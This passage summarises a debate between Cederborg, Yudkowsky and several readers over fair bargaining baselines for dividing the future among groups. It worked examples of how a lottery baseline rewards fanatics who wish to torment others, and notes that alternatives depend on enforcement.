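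Yudkowsky, who accepted the objection, illustrates it with figures. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, the lottery is worth 0.99 − (0.01 × 100), or −0.01, to the majority. They should accept any settlement better than that, including one in which the 1 per cent take the whole future but hurt nobody. If hell is 1,000 times as bad, the lottery is worth −9.01, and the majority should agree to a great deal of torment to avoid something worse, so people gain more by wishing to treat others more cruelly.

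Some of Cederborg's readers thought the problem would hardly arise in practice. One argued that people who advocate eternal torture are confused and would drop the idea on reflection, and that true fanatics are too rare to matter. The same reader suggested that engineered minds might be able to feel as much happiness as suffering. If hell were only as bad as heaven is good, the lottery would be worth 0.98 to the majority, and the fanatics could extract at most 2 per cent of its value. Excluding fanatics from the talks would also be possible, though the reader worried that excluding people in general makes agreement harder and could lead to war.

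Cederborg replied that the advantage goes to whoever in the group is most determined to hurt others, with or without religion. He imagines two animal rights activists who make the same speeches. Todd opposes all suffering. Jeff assumes that people eat meat out of ignorance, and when he learns that many would go on eating it after full reflection, he wants them punished. Nobody could have told the two apart beforehand, but under the lottery Jeff would have far more influence than many people like Todd.

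Grantors can instead choose a baseline in which a community that refuses the terms gets no share of space. What the community would have done to other people as dictator then has no effect on the bargain. But this baseline is useful only if the grantors can enforce it. A community with a real one in a hundred chance of seizing everything by force has about as much bargaining power as it would have had under the lottery.

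Another reader noted that strong parties also compare any deal with what they could get by force, and might prefer to kill a minority that strongly disagreed with them and negotiate with everyone else. A fair baseline would therefore also have to ensure that if the community refused a share on the grantors' terms, its members would at least keep their lives, their present home and their place on Earth.
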